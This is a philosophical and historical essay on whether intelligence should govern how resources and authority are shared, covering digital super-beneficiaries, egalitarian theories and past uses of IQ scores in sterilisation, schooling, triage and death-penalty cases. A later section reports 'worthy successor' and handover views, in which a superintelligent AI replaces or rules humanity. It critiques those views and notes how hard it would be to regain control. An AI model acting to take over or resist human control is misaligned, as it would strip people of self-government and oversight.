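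A being's intelligence often affects what kind of resources it needs more than how much it needs. In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer says that concern for American children requires us to teach them to read, while concern for pigs may require no more than company, food and room. Reading lessons would not benefit a pig, but that is no reason to give it less food.

### Utility monsters

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, which gains far more from any sacrifice than the people who make it lose. Utilitarians seem to have to sacrifice everyone to it, which Nozick thought refuted their theory. If Tom's multiplier rises from 3 to 1,000, his best share under utilitarianism rises from 90 units to 99.9999.

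Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, found it hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life. But it is easy to imagine millions of extra lives, which would add as much to total well-being. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that conscious machines could both live such lives and exist in such numbers. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a super-beneficiary, and distinguish it from a being with higher moral standing than a human.

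"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes nine ways a digital mind could become a super-beneficiary, a being that gains far more well-being from the same resources than a human does. For example, it could copy itself quickly, need few resources to stay alive, or think thousands of times faster than we do and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 months of digital life for each month of human life.

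Designers could also give digital minds more frequent pleasures, or more intense ones than a human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary argument that more intense pleasures are possible. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its future offspring, while no single meal can add nearly as many. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, and engineers would not have to copy that imbalance.

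If well-being consists of getting what one wants, designers could create minds with desires that are trivial to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. They could also try to create very strong desires, but the strength of desires is hard to compare between beings. A being's choices show how much it wants one thing compared with another, but not whether it wants something more than a different being does. Some methods solve this by giving every agent's preferences equal influence, but a digital thermostat might then count for as much as a person.

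Most of these routes don't require much intelligence, so an unintelligent but blissful program could be a super-beneficiary. Intelligence matters more if knowledge and achievement are good whether or not anyone enjoys them, because a superintelligent machine could have far more of both.

The ninth route is the size of the mind. If well-being grows faster than the resources needed to build a mind, a few giant minds produce the greatest total. If well-being grows more slowly, vast numbers of tiny minds do, and the greatest-total rule would favour the least intelligent beings that can feel anything. O'Brien's *Totalism, Animals and the Repugnant Conclusion* raises the same possibility about animals, since species differ in how efficiently they turn resources into welfare, and mice might do it better than humans. Rethink Priorities' *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results* discusses assumptions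 on which a chicken and a human can have about the same welfare at any given moment. So even someone who accepts the greatest-total rule has no general reason to favour intelligent beings.

### Sharing with super-beneficiaries

Many people who reject utilitarianism believe that nobody has to give away everything they own, and that the state may not take it all. Shulman and Bostrom argue that these people still have to consider super-beneficiaries, because states also distribute aid, natural resources and votes, and ordinary principles of fairness apply to those.

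Suppose a state pays 1,000 citizens a basic income of £20,000 each. If a million digital minds appear with an equal claim to it, the same budget pays everyone about £20. Humans can't live on that, though digital minds might. Dividing the money by benefit would be no better for humans, because it would fund a year of life for a digital mind over a day of life for a person. If each digital mind also had a vote, they could change the laws on tax and property.

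Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries would get 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. Utilitarians would lose almost nothing. Humans might find this split more than 90% as good as having everything, because digital minds could create astronomical wealth. If they made the economy a billion times larger, humans' 0.01% share would be 100,000 times the size of today's economy.

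Making the arrangement last would be harder. Humans would need protection from beings that outnumber and outthink them, and the protection would have to be fair to those beings. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether we would accept the same rules for people. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would surely limit how many babies each person could make. It would then be fair to limit how much digital minds copy themselves, or to make a mind share its vote with its copies.

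They are more doubtful about simply favouring our own kind. States spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners, but people have used similar reasoning to defend oppressing other races. Favouring our own kind might not exclude the machines either, since an AI that works alongside us could be closer to us socially than a stranger on another continent.

Shulman and Bostrom's most troubling suggestion is to design digital minds that want to protect human privileges. We would probably object to parents who genetically engineered their children to be content with a smaller share. Shulman and Bostrom answer that programmers have to give a machine some preferences, and that it might hold these without inner conflict. This may make the design permissible, but a machine's consent is weak evidence that the division is fair if we built it to consent.

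The philosopher FSH, in a draft on LessWrong, looks for a theory of value that would justify keeping humans at all. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's well-being. Replacing the human is better even under prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, for example by adding up the square roots of everyone's well-being. If the human's well-being is 1, she adds 1 to the total, while the ten super-beneficiaries add 10 × √100 = 100. Every such replacement improves the world by this measure, so the best world has no humans in it.

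FSH's solution is to take the square root of each group's total well-being, so the well-being of humans gets its own square root however many super-beneficiaries exist. If super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, the best share for humans is about 0.1%. If they are 10,000 times as efficient, the best share is 0.01%, the same as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. With logarithms in place of square roots, the best share for humans is 50%.

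These figures depend on how we count groups. If there were ten kinds of digital mind and each counted as a group, the logarithmic rule would leave humans with one eleventh of the resources. FSH suggests drawing the lines between groups where they help to explain large differences in well-being. That will be hard with digital minds, because some of them could differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat.

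### Equality and the mice

The rule of equal well-being sends resources in the other direction. If animals count equally, it seems to require people to transfer a great deal to mice. Kagan uses this result to argue for a hierarchy of moral standing. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne called the result the "Problematic Conclusion", according to a blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre.

One answer, which Vallentyne considers, is to judge well-being relative to a being's cognitive capacity. Suppose a mouse has a well-being of 2 out of a possible 2.5, and a person has 40 out of a possible 100. The mouse is at 80% of its capacity and the person is at 40%, so the person has the stronger claim. A machine with a well-being of 1,000 out of a possible 10,000 would have 25 times as much well-being as the person but be at only 10% of its capacity, so it would have the strongest claim of all. Judging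 well-being this way keeps resources from going to mice, but it would also support moving resources from us to a superintelligence.

The puzzle may be less serious in practice because, as Crummett (2021) argues in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, we can do very little for a mouse. He is replying to Kagan, who imagines a state that leaves out expensive cheeses for mice. Suppose the same money could buy cheese that raises a mouse's well-being from 2 to 2.1, or medicine that raises a person's from 20 to 25. Even if we divide each gain by the recipient's starting level, the cheese counts for 0.05 and the medicine for 0.25. Crummett adds that beings with greater mental capacities can probably suffer more, so the worst-off humans may be worse off than any mouse.

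Kagan still finds it absurd to call the gap between people and mice unfair in itself. Crummett answers with an example from fantasy stories, where elves have minds much like ours but live many times longer. Hardly any readers think society should heavily favour humans to make up for their shorter lives. An elf philosopher could therefore use Kagan's reasoning to conclude that humans have lower moral standing than elves.

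Crummett's explanation is that people mind inequality less when nature causes it. If they are right to, the gap between people and mice isn't unfair even if both have equal standing. If they are wrong to, we shouldn't trust the feeling that the gap is harmless. Either way, Kagan's argument doesn't show that mice have lower standing.

### Talent as luck

People who score high on intelligence tests owe some of their advantage to nature. Luck egalitarians think society should remove the effects of luck that nobody chose, so being born with less talent gives a person a claim to compensation. On this view, if intelligence should affect how we divide resources at all, people with less of it should usually get more.

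Even so, a luck egalitarian would compensate people for having worse lives, not according to their scores. A man with a low score may need no compensation if he has good friends and a job he likes, while a brilliant woman in constant pain may need a lot.

Social egalitarians such as the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson reject compensation for lack of talent. In the film *Amadeus*, the composer Salieri is driven mad by resentment of Mozart's greater gift, although he has a prestigious post and a good income. Anderson thinks Salieri has suffered no injustice. She objects to inequalities that cause, express or result from an unjust social hierarchy. In a 1999 essay, she imagined the insulting letters officials would have to send with the compensation, telling people that they were stupid or untalented. A state that gave bigger shares to high scorers would insult low scorers in the same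 way and give them no compensation.

On both views, a low score doesn't weaken anyone's claim to what they need. *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* (1978) makes Jefferson's point about both race and sex, though it criticises Singer's view of animals.

What people deserve normally depends on what they do, such as how hard they try or how well they treat others, so being intelligent doesn't by itself make someone deserve more. If one student gets 80% in an exam after two hours of study and another gets 70% after twenty, we can't tell from their scores who deserves more. If a high scorer deserves a reward for the years of study that made them so capable, we would have to measure the study.

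Rawls went further and doubted that people deserve credit even for the character that makes them work hard, since it depends on a fortunate upbringing. His argument would weaken everyone's claims based on desert, including those of the intelligent. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a harder case, a digital mind that begins life with perfect moral motivation and never does wrong. It would behave better than any human, although its designers did all the work of making it good.

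### Paying for contribution

A better argument is that intelligent people produce more, and that those who produce more should get more. This principle would need to measure how much each person produces, which we can often observe directly. If one baker makes 200 loaves and another makes 100, we don't need an intelligence test to compare their output.

When output is hard to observe, an intelligence test is a fairly poor substitute for measuring it. By recent estimates, general ability accounts for only about 5 to 10% of the differences in job performance. Its link with soldiering skill in the US Army project was stronger, but still left more than half of the differences unexplained.

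Sometimes there is no fact about how much each person contributed. Suppose two people are paid £100 to carry a piano downstairs, and neither could do it alone. If either dropped out, neither would be paid, so each can claim to have added the full £100. They have to agree on a split, and even a perfect measure of their strength or intelligence would not determine it.

We might also pay productive people more to encourage them. Suppose Ida and Tom would each get 50 units under equal division, but Tom would work harder for a bigger share and raise the total to 140. Ida could then get 60 and Tom 80. Rawls accepted inequalities like this, which make the worst-off better off. To set the right bonus, we would need to know how much harder Tom works for more pay. A brilliant mathematician needs no bonus if she would prove the same theorems for an average salary, but a mediocre plumber might need one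 to work on Sundays.

Contribution is also not enough by itself to create a claim to resources. A tractor contributes a great deal to a harvest but is owed none of it, because it has no interests. If an AI system also has no interests, its work earns money only for its owner. If it does have interests, it may have a claim to some of what it produces, but so may a much less intelligent machine that has interests and does useful work.

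### Knowing better and being in charge

Goddard wanted intelligent people to plan for everyone else. That is an argument for giving them control of resources, which is different from letting them use those resources for their own benefit. The trustees of a pension fund may control a billion pounds because they are good at investing, but they can't spend it on themselves. In the same way, being fit to decide for others can't justify having a better house.

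It may not justify control either. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls the inference the "expert/boss fallacy". For example, a friend who is a dietician may know what you should have for dinner, but she has no right to order you to eat it.

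Estlund thinks legitimate power needs a justification that all reasonable points of view can accept, and that reasonable people will always disagree about who is wise enough to rule. The difficulty of weighting abilities supports his view, because if two sensible weightings put different people at the top, those who lose power under one can reasonably ask why officials chose it. Estlund adds that an educated ruling group might share biases that cancel out its extra knowledge.

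The American philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right not to live under incompetent decisions. We wouldn't accept the verdict of a jury that had ignored the evidence, and he thinks we shouldn't accept the verdict of voters who do the same. This is a serious argument, but it supports a minimum standard for anyone with power, not more power for whoever scores highest. Competence also depends on knowing the subject and caring about the people affected, and an intelligence test measures neither. Without that concern for others, a ruler's intelligence can make her better at robbing people.

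Defenders of rule by the wise can point out that we accept some authority based on knowing better. A father may stop a toddler from running into the road, and a superintelligent AI might understand the world better than we do by as much as the father understands traffic better than the toddler. But the father's authority shrinks as the child grows, and a court can take it away if he abuses it, while an all-powerful AI's authority might have neither limit.

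### The worthy successor

Some people nevertheless think a greater mind should take over from us. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, calls such a mind a "worthy successor". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a symposium he organised in New York, whose guests included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella argues that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compares it to a flame that humanity is carrying for now. He thinks that if AI could carry it much further, and have joys and forms of value we can't imagine, we should let it, even if humans die out.

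The best argument for this view is that any standard that ranks human minds above those of mice could also rank some minds above ours. Google co-founder Larry Page made a related point in 2015 when he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. Shapiro, who used to hold the successionist view and now rejects it, still thinks that no scientific principle requires humans to always be superior to machines (*AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, 2026).

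Succession also comes in milder forms. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent its extinction. In case disaster threatens to end humanity anyway, they suggest a successor that could preserve and hand down that value. *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, an episode of Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, presents the astronomer Martin Rees's view that losing our species would be less of a tragedy than losing the chance of a more diverse and potent future.

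As the title of that episode suggests, the argument depends on consciousness. A machine that surpassed us at everything but felt nothing would put out Faggella's flame. AIXI, which scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure, might do so, since its definition does not mention feelings. *Alignment and succession*, a post on LessWrong, argues against maximising formal definitions of value, including a formalised intelligence. One reader agrees and adds that we should be extremely sceptical of any mathematics that ranks a uniform cloud of gas highest.

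The Vox article objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. This doesn't refute Faggella, because a conscious AI would be someone too, and its joys would be valuable to it. But the people it replaced would lose everything, and many philosophers think we have much stronger reasons to avoid harming existing people than to create new happy ones. Shulman and Bostrom point out a problem with the strictest version of that idea, which is that it gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born. Even a moderate version, though, would make replacement hard to justify when sharing is possible. Under Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, AI could achieve almost as much of what Faggella wants with 99.99% of the resources, without anyone having to die.

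A more common proposal is handover, in which humans survive but an AI directs the future. The writer Scott Alexander would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit, provided we were first satisfied that its aims were good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, asks how we could ever establish this, what democracy would mean afterwards, and when most of humanity would get to consent. Estlund's objection applies here too, since the AI's wisdom would not entitle it to rule us.

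Some people accept handover because they see no alternative. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recently denied that he or the company supports it, but Williams (2026) doubts the denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi thinks that most AI companies and their leaders know people don't want handover but have no better plan. He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI. If he is right, building such systems may lead to handover, but they would not have earned control by being more intelligent.

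Alexander's version at least begins with a human decision, and people can choose to give power to someone who knows better, as a patient does with a surgeon. But patients can change surgeons, and voters can remove a government. A handover of power would need an equally reliable way to take control back from a system that is better than we are at planning, persuasion and computer security.

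## What happened when institutions allocated by test score

For more than a century, schools, courts, hospitals and states have used intelligence scores, or labels based on them, to decide how to treat people. They have chosen to respond to low scores with extra teaching for some people, forced sterilization for others, and protection from execution for a few.

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised their tests to find children who needed special teaching. In October 1904 the French education minister appointed a commission on schooling for children then called "defective". The commission decided that no child should leave an ordinary class for a special one without an examination, but it did not work out how to conduct one. Binet and Simon (1916), in *The Development of Intelligence in Children*, describe the usual practice, in which doctors went by a general impression. One child arrived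 at an asylum's colony with four certificates, which gave the diagnoses imbecile, idiot, feeble-minded and degenerate. A doctor might also unintentionally rate children low on arrival and high on departure, which would make the treatment look effective.

Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, did not trust parents, who might even teach a child to act slow to get the child free board and lodging. He instead used a series of tasks in order of difficulty, starting with following a lighted match with the eyes. The examination took no more than twenty minutes and required no reading or writing. Binet wanted to find out only the child's present state, and left open whether the child could improve.

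Binet's use of the scores was the reverse of step 5, because the children who did worst got the extra teaching. The commission had already decided that slower children should benefit from schooling, and Binet's tests only helped to find them.

### Recruits, institutions and sterilisation

Henry Goddard, who ran a research laboratory at an institution in Vineland, New Jersey, learned of Binet's tests in 1908 and began using them on the children there. By 1916 the laboratory had distributed 22,000 copies of a pamphlet about the tests and 88,000 record forms. In the introduction to Lewis Terman's American version of the tests, the editor reported a confident prediction that intelligence tests would become as routine in schools as blood counts in medicine.

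During the First World War, psychologists tested about 1.75 million US Army draftees, according to EBSCO. They hoped to sort the men into suitable jobs, but *Intelligence Tests and the Immigration Act of 1924* (Snyderman and Herrnstein, 1983) notes that the tests came too late to have any practical effect on job assignments. Using the scores might have sorted the men badly, since the most common score on six of the eight parts of the main written test was zero.

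The tests had more effect on people in institutions. Goddard had coined the word "moron" for people he considered feeble-minded but others could easily mistake for normal. In 1924 the psychologist Fred Kuhlman wrote that intelligence tests "decide the fate of thousands of human beings every year", according to Facing History & Ourselves' *Racism and Intelligence Test Scores*.

Carrie Buck was eighteen in 1924, when the superintendent of a Virginia institution for the "feeble-minded" sought to sterilise her under a new state law. Witnesses at her trial put her mental age at nine and that of her mother, who lived in the same institution, at just under eight. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the sterilisation order in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), with one justice dissenting. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, cited no test or score but accepted that Buck, her mother and her baby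 were all feeble-minded. He wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough" and compared sterilisation to compulsory vaccination.

The evidence was weak. Buck's foster family had taken her out of school after the sixth grade, and a social worker had judged her baby, Vivian, by a look that seemed "not quite normal". Vivian later made her school's honour roll, and died at eight. US states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws.

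Even accurate scores would not have justified the order, because a mental age of nine is not evidence for two other assumptions Holmes needed: that Buck's condition was hereditary, and that a state may operate on people against their will to spare the public a burden.

### What the tests did not do in 1924

Many accounts also blame the Army tests for the Immigration Act of 1924, which set quotas that favoured northern and western Europeans. Gould (1981), in *Yerkes' Army Intelligence Tests*, an extract from *The Mismeasure of Man*, wrote that congressional debates "frequently invoked the army data", and that the harsh quotas might never have become law without those data and eugenicist propaganda.

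Snyderman and Herrnstein found little support for this in the record. The Act's 32 sections contain nothing about intelligence or tests. In more than 600 pages of floor debate, the test results came up once, when Representative Sam McReynolds cited them against immigrants and Representative Emanuel Celler rebutted him the same day. Congress called none of the leading testers as witnesses. A campaigner did recommend a 1923 book by the psychologist Carl Brigham to a Senate committee. Brigham had used the Army data to argue for admitting only "Nordic" immigrants. The chairman called the book able but said the senators could not take the Army results "as a real test".

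Snyderman and Herrnstein admit that they did not search the committee hearings exhaustively, and Richard Herrnstein, a defender of testing, later co-wrote *The Bell Curve*. But Davis, in *Neo-Lysenkoism, IQ, and the press*, another attack on Gould, reports that the psychologist Franz Samelson also found that no psychologist had testified. Congress would probably have passed the law without the tests, since its members talked mostly about cheap labour and supposed racial inferiority. Brigham's book may still have made those prejudices more respectable, an effect nobody could detect by searching the debates.

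Foreign-born recruits who had lived in America for more than 20 years scored as well as native-born ones, while recent arrivals scored lower. Brigham concluded that newer immigrants were innately less intelligent, but this was doubtful. His critics attributed the gap to differences in language and familiarity with American life, and he withdrew his conclusions in 1930.

### The eleven-plus

After the Education Act of 1944, most children in England took the eleven-plus, an exam at about age eleven that usually included an intelligence test as well as arithmetic and English. Those with the highest scores, roughly a fifth to a quarter, went to grammar schools, which prepared pupils for university and the professions. Most of the others went to secondary modern schools, which offered a more practical education. Most areas abandoned the system in the 1960s and 1970s, though some still use it.

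The pass mark depended on how many grammar school places an area had, so a child who passed in one county could have failed with the same score in another. Many authorities also required girls to score higher than boys to pass, because girls did better at that age and would otherwise have taken more than half the places.

In 1957 Alfred Yates and Douglas Pidgeon, researchers at the National Foundation for Educational Research, estimated that even good selection procedures put about one child in ten in the wrong type of school. If grammar schools took 20 of every 100 children, ten mistakes would mean five children wrongly admitted and five wrongly left out, so a quarter of the grammar school places would go to the wrong children.

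Even a test that perfectly predicted who would do best at a grammar school would not have shown who would gain most from going there, because a child who would do well anywhere might gain little. The economist Damon Clark (2010) compared pupils in East Yorkshire who had scored just above and just below the level needed for a place. Grammar schools had only small effects on these pupils' later test scores, but larger effects on whether they took academic courses and went to university. Simon Burgess, Matt Dickson and Lindsey Macmillan later compared adults from selective areas with adults from similar areas without selection. The gap between high and low earners was wider among those from selective areas, partly because their low earners earned less. The system therefore seems to have helped some of the children it selected and left some other children worse off.

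### Arguments against spending on low scorers

In 1969 Arthur Jensen opened an article in the *Harvard Educational Review* by saying that compensatory education (extra teaching for disadvantaged children) had apparently failed. IQ gains from such programmes were small or soon faded. Jensen estimated that genes accounted for about 80% of the differences in IQ among individuals, and thought it reasonable to suspect that they also contributed to the gap between the average scores of Black and white Americans. He suggested that schools keep teaching low scorers, but in ways that relied more on memory and less on abstract reasoning. Opponents of spending on poor children nevertheless used the article to support their case.

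The geneticist Richard Lewontin replied in 1970 that genetic differences within groups don't explain a difference between groups. If a gardener sows half a bag of mixed seed in rich soil and the other half in poor soil, the plants within each plot differ in height only because of their genes, but the difference between the plots comes entirely from the soil. In 1996 a task force of the American Psychological Association found little direct evidence on what causes the test score gap between Black and white Americans, and judged that the evidence there was did not support a genetic explanation.

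Another weakness of the argument about spending is that IQ may be the wrong measure of success. In the 1960s the Perry Preschool project in Michigan randomly assigned 123 poor Black children to a preschool programme or a comparison group. The programme's effect on IQ had largely disappeared within a few years. But by age 40, 36% of those who attended had been arrested five or more times, against 55% of the comparison group, and 60% earned at least $20,000 a year, against 40%. The study was small, but a funder who judged the programme by IQ would have stopped paying for it too soon.

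Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray went further in *The Bell Curve* (1994), arguing that among young white Americans, a low test score predicted poverty better than their parents' social position did. They wanted to move some federal education money from disadvantaged to gifted pupils, and to end benefits that they thought encouraged poor women to have children. They also accepted that nobody deserves a low IQ, and favoured supplementing the wages of low earners.

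Critics reanalysed the same survey. In *Inequality by Design* (1996), the sociologist Claude Fischer and colleagues used fuller measures of social background and found that background mattered at least as much as test scores. Christopher Winship and Sanders Korenman estimated that each extra year of education raised a person's score by 2 to 4 IQ points. If so, a low score may partly result from a lack of schooling, which makes it a poor reason to provide less.

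Like Goddard's scores, the findings in *The Bell Curve* could also support the opposite policy of spending more on low scorers because they are more likely to be poor.

### Ventilators

In early 2020, hospitals feared running out of ventilators for COVID-19 patients. Alabama's 2010 emergency plan described people with severe "mental retardation", which usually meant an IQ below about 35 or 40, as possibly poor candidates for a ventilator. Disability organisations complained to the federal health department, and in April 2020 Alabama withdrew the plan and agreed not to use such criteria.

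In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advised doctors in March 2020 to consult a frailty scale when deciding who should get intensive care. The scale rated anyone who needed help with washing or dressing as frail, including many healthy people with learning disabilities. Within days, the institute told doctors not to use the scale for people with learning disabilities or other stable long-term disabilities.

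Doctors who want to save as many lives as possible need to know how much a ventilator would improve each patient's chance of survival. Some people with an intellectual disability have a weak heart, as do some people without a disability, and a doctor can examine the heart directly. If two patients would benefit equally, a doctor who puts the one with the lower IQ second is assuming that a less intelligent person's life is worth less.

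### Five scores and a cutoff of 70

In American death penalty cases, a low IQ score can help spare a person from execution. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court held that executing people with intellectual disabilities is cruel and unusual punishment. *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the Court considered such people less to blame for their crimes and less likely to be deterred by the threat of execution. The Court left the states to decide who qualifies. Alabama requires an IQ of 70 or below, substantial problems in everyday life, and evidence that both appeared before age 18.

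Florida used to refuse to hear further evidence of intellectual disability from prisoners facing execution unless they had an IQ score of 70 or below. Freddie Hall had seven scores between 71 and 80. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the US Supreme Court rejected the rule because IQ tests are imprecise, and wrote that intellectual disability "is a condition, not a number". In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), it considered a prisoner with a score of 74, which meant a range of 69 to 79 after allowing for measurement error. Texas judges had set aside the lower part of the range because he might have been depressed or not trying. The Court held that they could not do this, and had to consider how he coped with everyday life.

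Neither case settled how to weigh several scores from the same person. Joseph Smith, whom an Alabama jury convicted of murdering Durk Van Dam during a robbery in 1997, had IQ scores of 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. A federal judge called it a close case. According to Education Week (2025), the judge credited evidence that Smith had struggled with employment, money and schoolwork. The judge found him intellectually disabled and vacated the death sentence. An appeals court agreed, and Alabama appealed to the Supreme Court.

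The dispute depends on measurement error. If someone could take an IQ test many times without practice or tiredness affecting the results, the scores would still vary around an average, which psychologists call the person's true score. The standard error of measurement is the typical size of that variation. For Smith's score of 72 it was 3 points, which gives a range of 69 to 75. About two thirds of ranges calculated this way contain the true score. Doubling the width, which gives 66 to 78 for Smith, raises that to about 95%.

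If each test had a standard error of 3 and every true score had been equally likely beforehand, the 72 alone would imply about a 25% chance that Smith's true score was 70 or below. The average of all five scores is 74.6. If the tests' errors were independent, the standard error of the average would be 3 ÷ √5, or about 1.3, and the chance would fall to about 3 in 10,000. But something that distorts one test may distort all of them. If half of the error variance were common to all five tests, the chance would be about 2%.

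The result also depends on how a court combines the scores:

| Method | Result for Smith |
|---|---|
| Lowest score minus one standard error | 69 |
| Median | 74 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Highest score | 78 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.9 | 73.5 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.7 | 70.9 |

A composite ranks someone's combined result against those of the whole population. Smith's composite is lower than the average of the five scores because doing badly on all five tests is rarer than doing badly on one. With a standard error of 3 for each test, the 95% range around the composite would be about 71 to 76 in the first case and 68 to 74 in the second. Whether the range reaches 70 therefore depends on how closely the tests correlate.

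On 21 May 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed *Hamm v. Smith* in one sentence, as a case it should not have agreed to hear. The Court did not announce the vote, but four justices dissented, so The New Republic infers that Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett joined the three liberals to dismiss it. Smith therefore remains protected from execution, according to The Arc. Petrie-Flom Center's *Intellectual Disability, Geography, and a Life or Death Decision* (2026) notes that the question stays with the states. Many defendants in the 27 states with the death penalty have borderline IQ scores, according to ABA Journal.

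Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Ketanji Brown Jackson, explained the dismissal. Both sides agreed that the Constitution prescribes no single formula for combining the scores, and Alabama had not asked the lower courts to use one. The three experts who testified, including Alabama's own, had all used clinical judgement rather than any of the methods that Alabama later proposed. Sotomayor also thought the trial judge had followed *Hall* and *Moore* by considering the scores along with evidence about Smith's life.

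In his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hamm v. Smith*, Justice Samuel Alito objected to relying on the bottom of the range around the lowest score. The lowest score is probably the least accurate, he argued, and the bottom of its range is the least likely part. He said that tiredness, anxiety or lack of effort can lower a score, but nothing makes a test overestimate someone's intelligence. He would have let courts use a composite, the median, or an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster. Without clear rules, he warned, a prisoner's life would depend on which expert a judge believed. Justice Clarence Thomas wanted to overrule *Atkins*, and pointed out that Smith reads at an eleventh-grade level.

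Alito was right that the lowest score is a poor guide when there are four others. Judging by the scores alone, Smith's true score was probably above 70. But Sotomayor replied that experts disagree about the higher scores too. One professional association argues that when several scores cluster far below 100, the true score may be lower still, and the lower composites show how. Sotomayor also pointed out that one of Alito's three methods relies on an expert's judgement, which he wanted to avoid.

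A formula would make cases more consistent, but someone would still have to choose it. Blameworthiness does not change between an IQ of 70 and 71. The cutoff is two standard deviations below the average, a convention psychologists adopted for diagnosis. Alito himself noted that before *Atkins*, juries could directly consider how a defendant's disability affected his self-control and his understanding of what he did. Those effects are more relevant to blame than his IQ or wealth, though juries can be inconsistent too, and a mistake about a person with a disability could be fatal.

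### Scores against judgement

The best defence of testing is that subjective judgement is often worse. Davis points out that when Goddard tested immigrants at Ellis Island, officials were already turning people away on subjective impressions, and Goddard hoped to give them something more reliable. His results were poor, but the aim was reasonable. A 2000 review of 136 studies by the psychologist William Grove and colleagues found that formulas predicted outcomes about 10% more accurately, on average, than experts did. The formulas used many kinds of information, so this finding supports consistent rules more than it supports IQ.

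Snyderman and Rothman's *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing* found that experts generally thought the tests valid and useful, though somewhat biased by race and social class. A biased test can still be fairer than a teacher with stronger biases. The sociologists Jean Floud and A. H. Halsey found that working-class children won a smaller share of grammar school places after part of Hertfordshire dropped the intelligence test from its eleven-plus in the 1950s.

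Until 2005, a large Florida school district relied on parents and teachers to nominate children for its gifted programme. It then began screening every second-grade child with a short test and giving those who did well a full IQ test. The economists David Card and Laura Giuliano (2016) found that the number of Black children in the programme rose by about 80% and the number of Hispanic children by about 130%. The standards for admission had not changed, so teachers and parents had been overlooking children who qualified.

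The district required an IQ of 130 from most children, but only 116 from children who were poor or still learning English. Someone could defend the lower cutoff by arguing that these children had had fewer chances to develop their abilities or would gain more from the programme. The parents of a better-off child with an IQ of 125 might disagree, even if both sides accepted every score.
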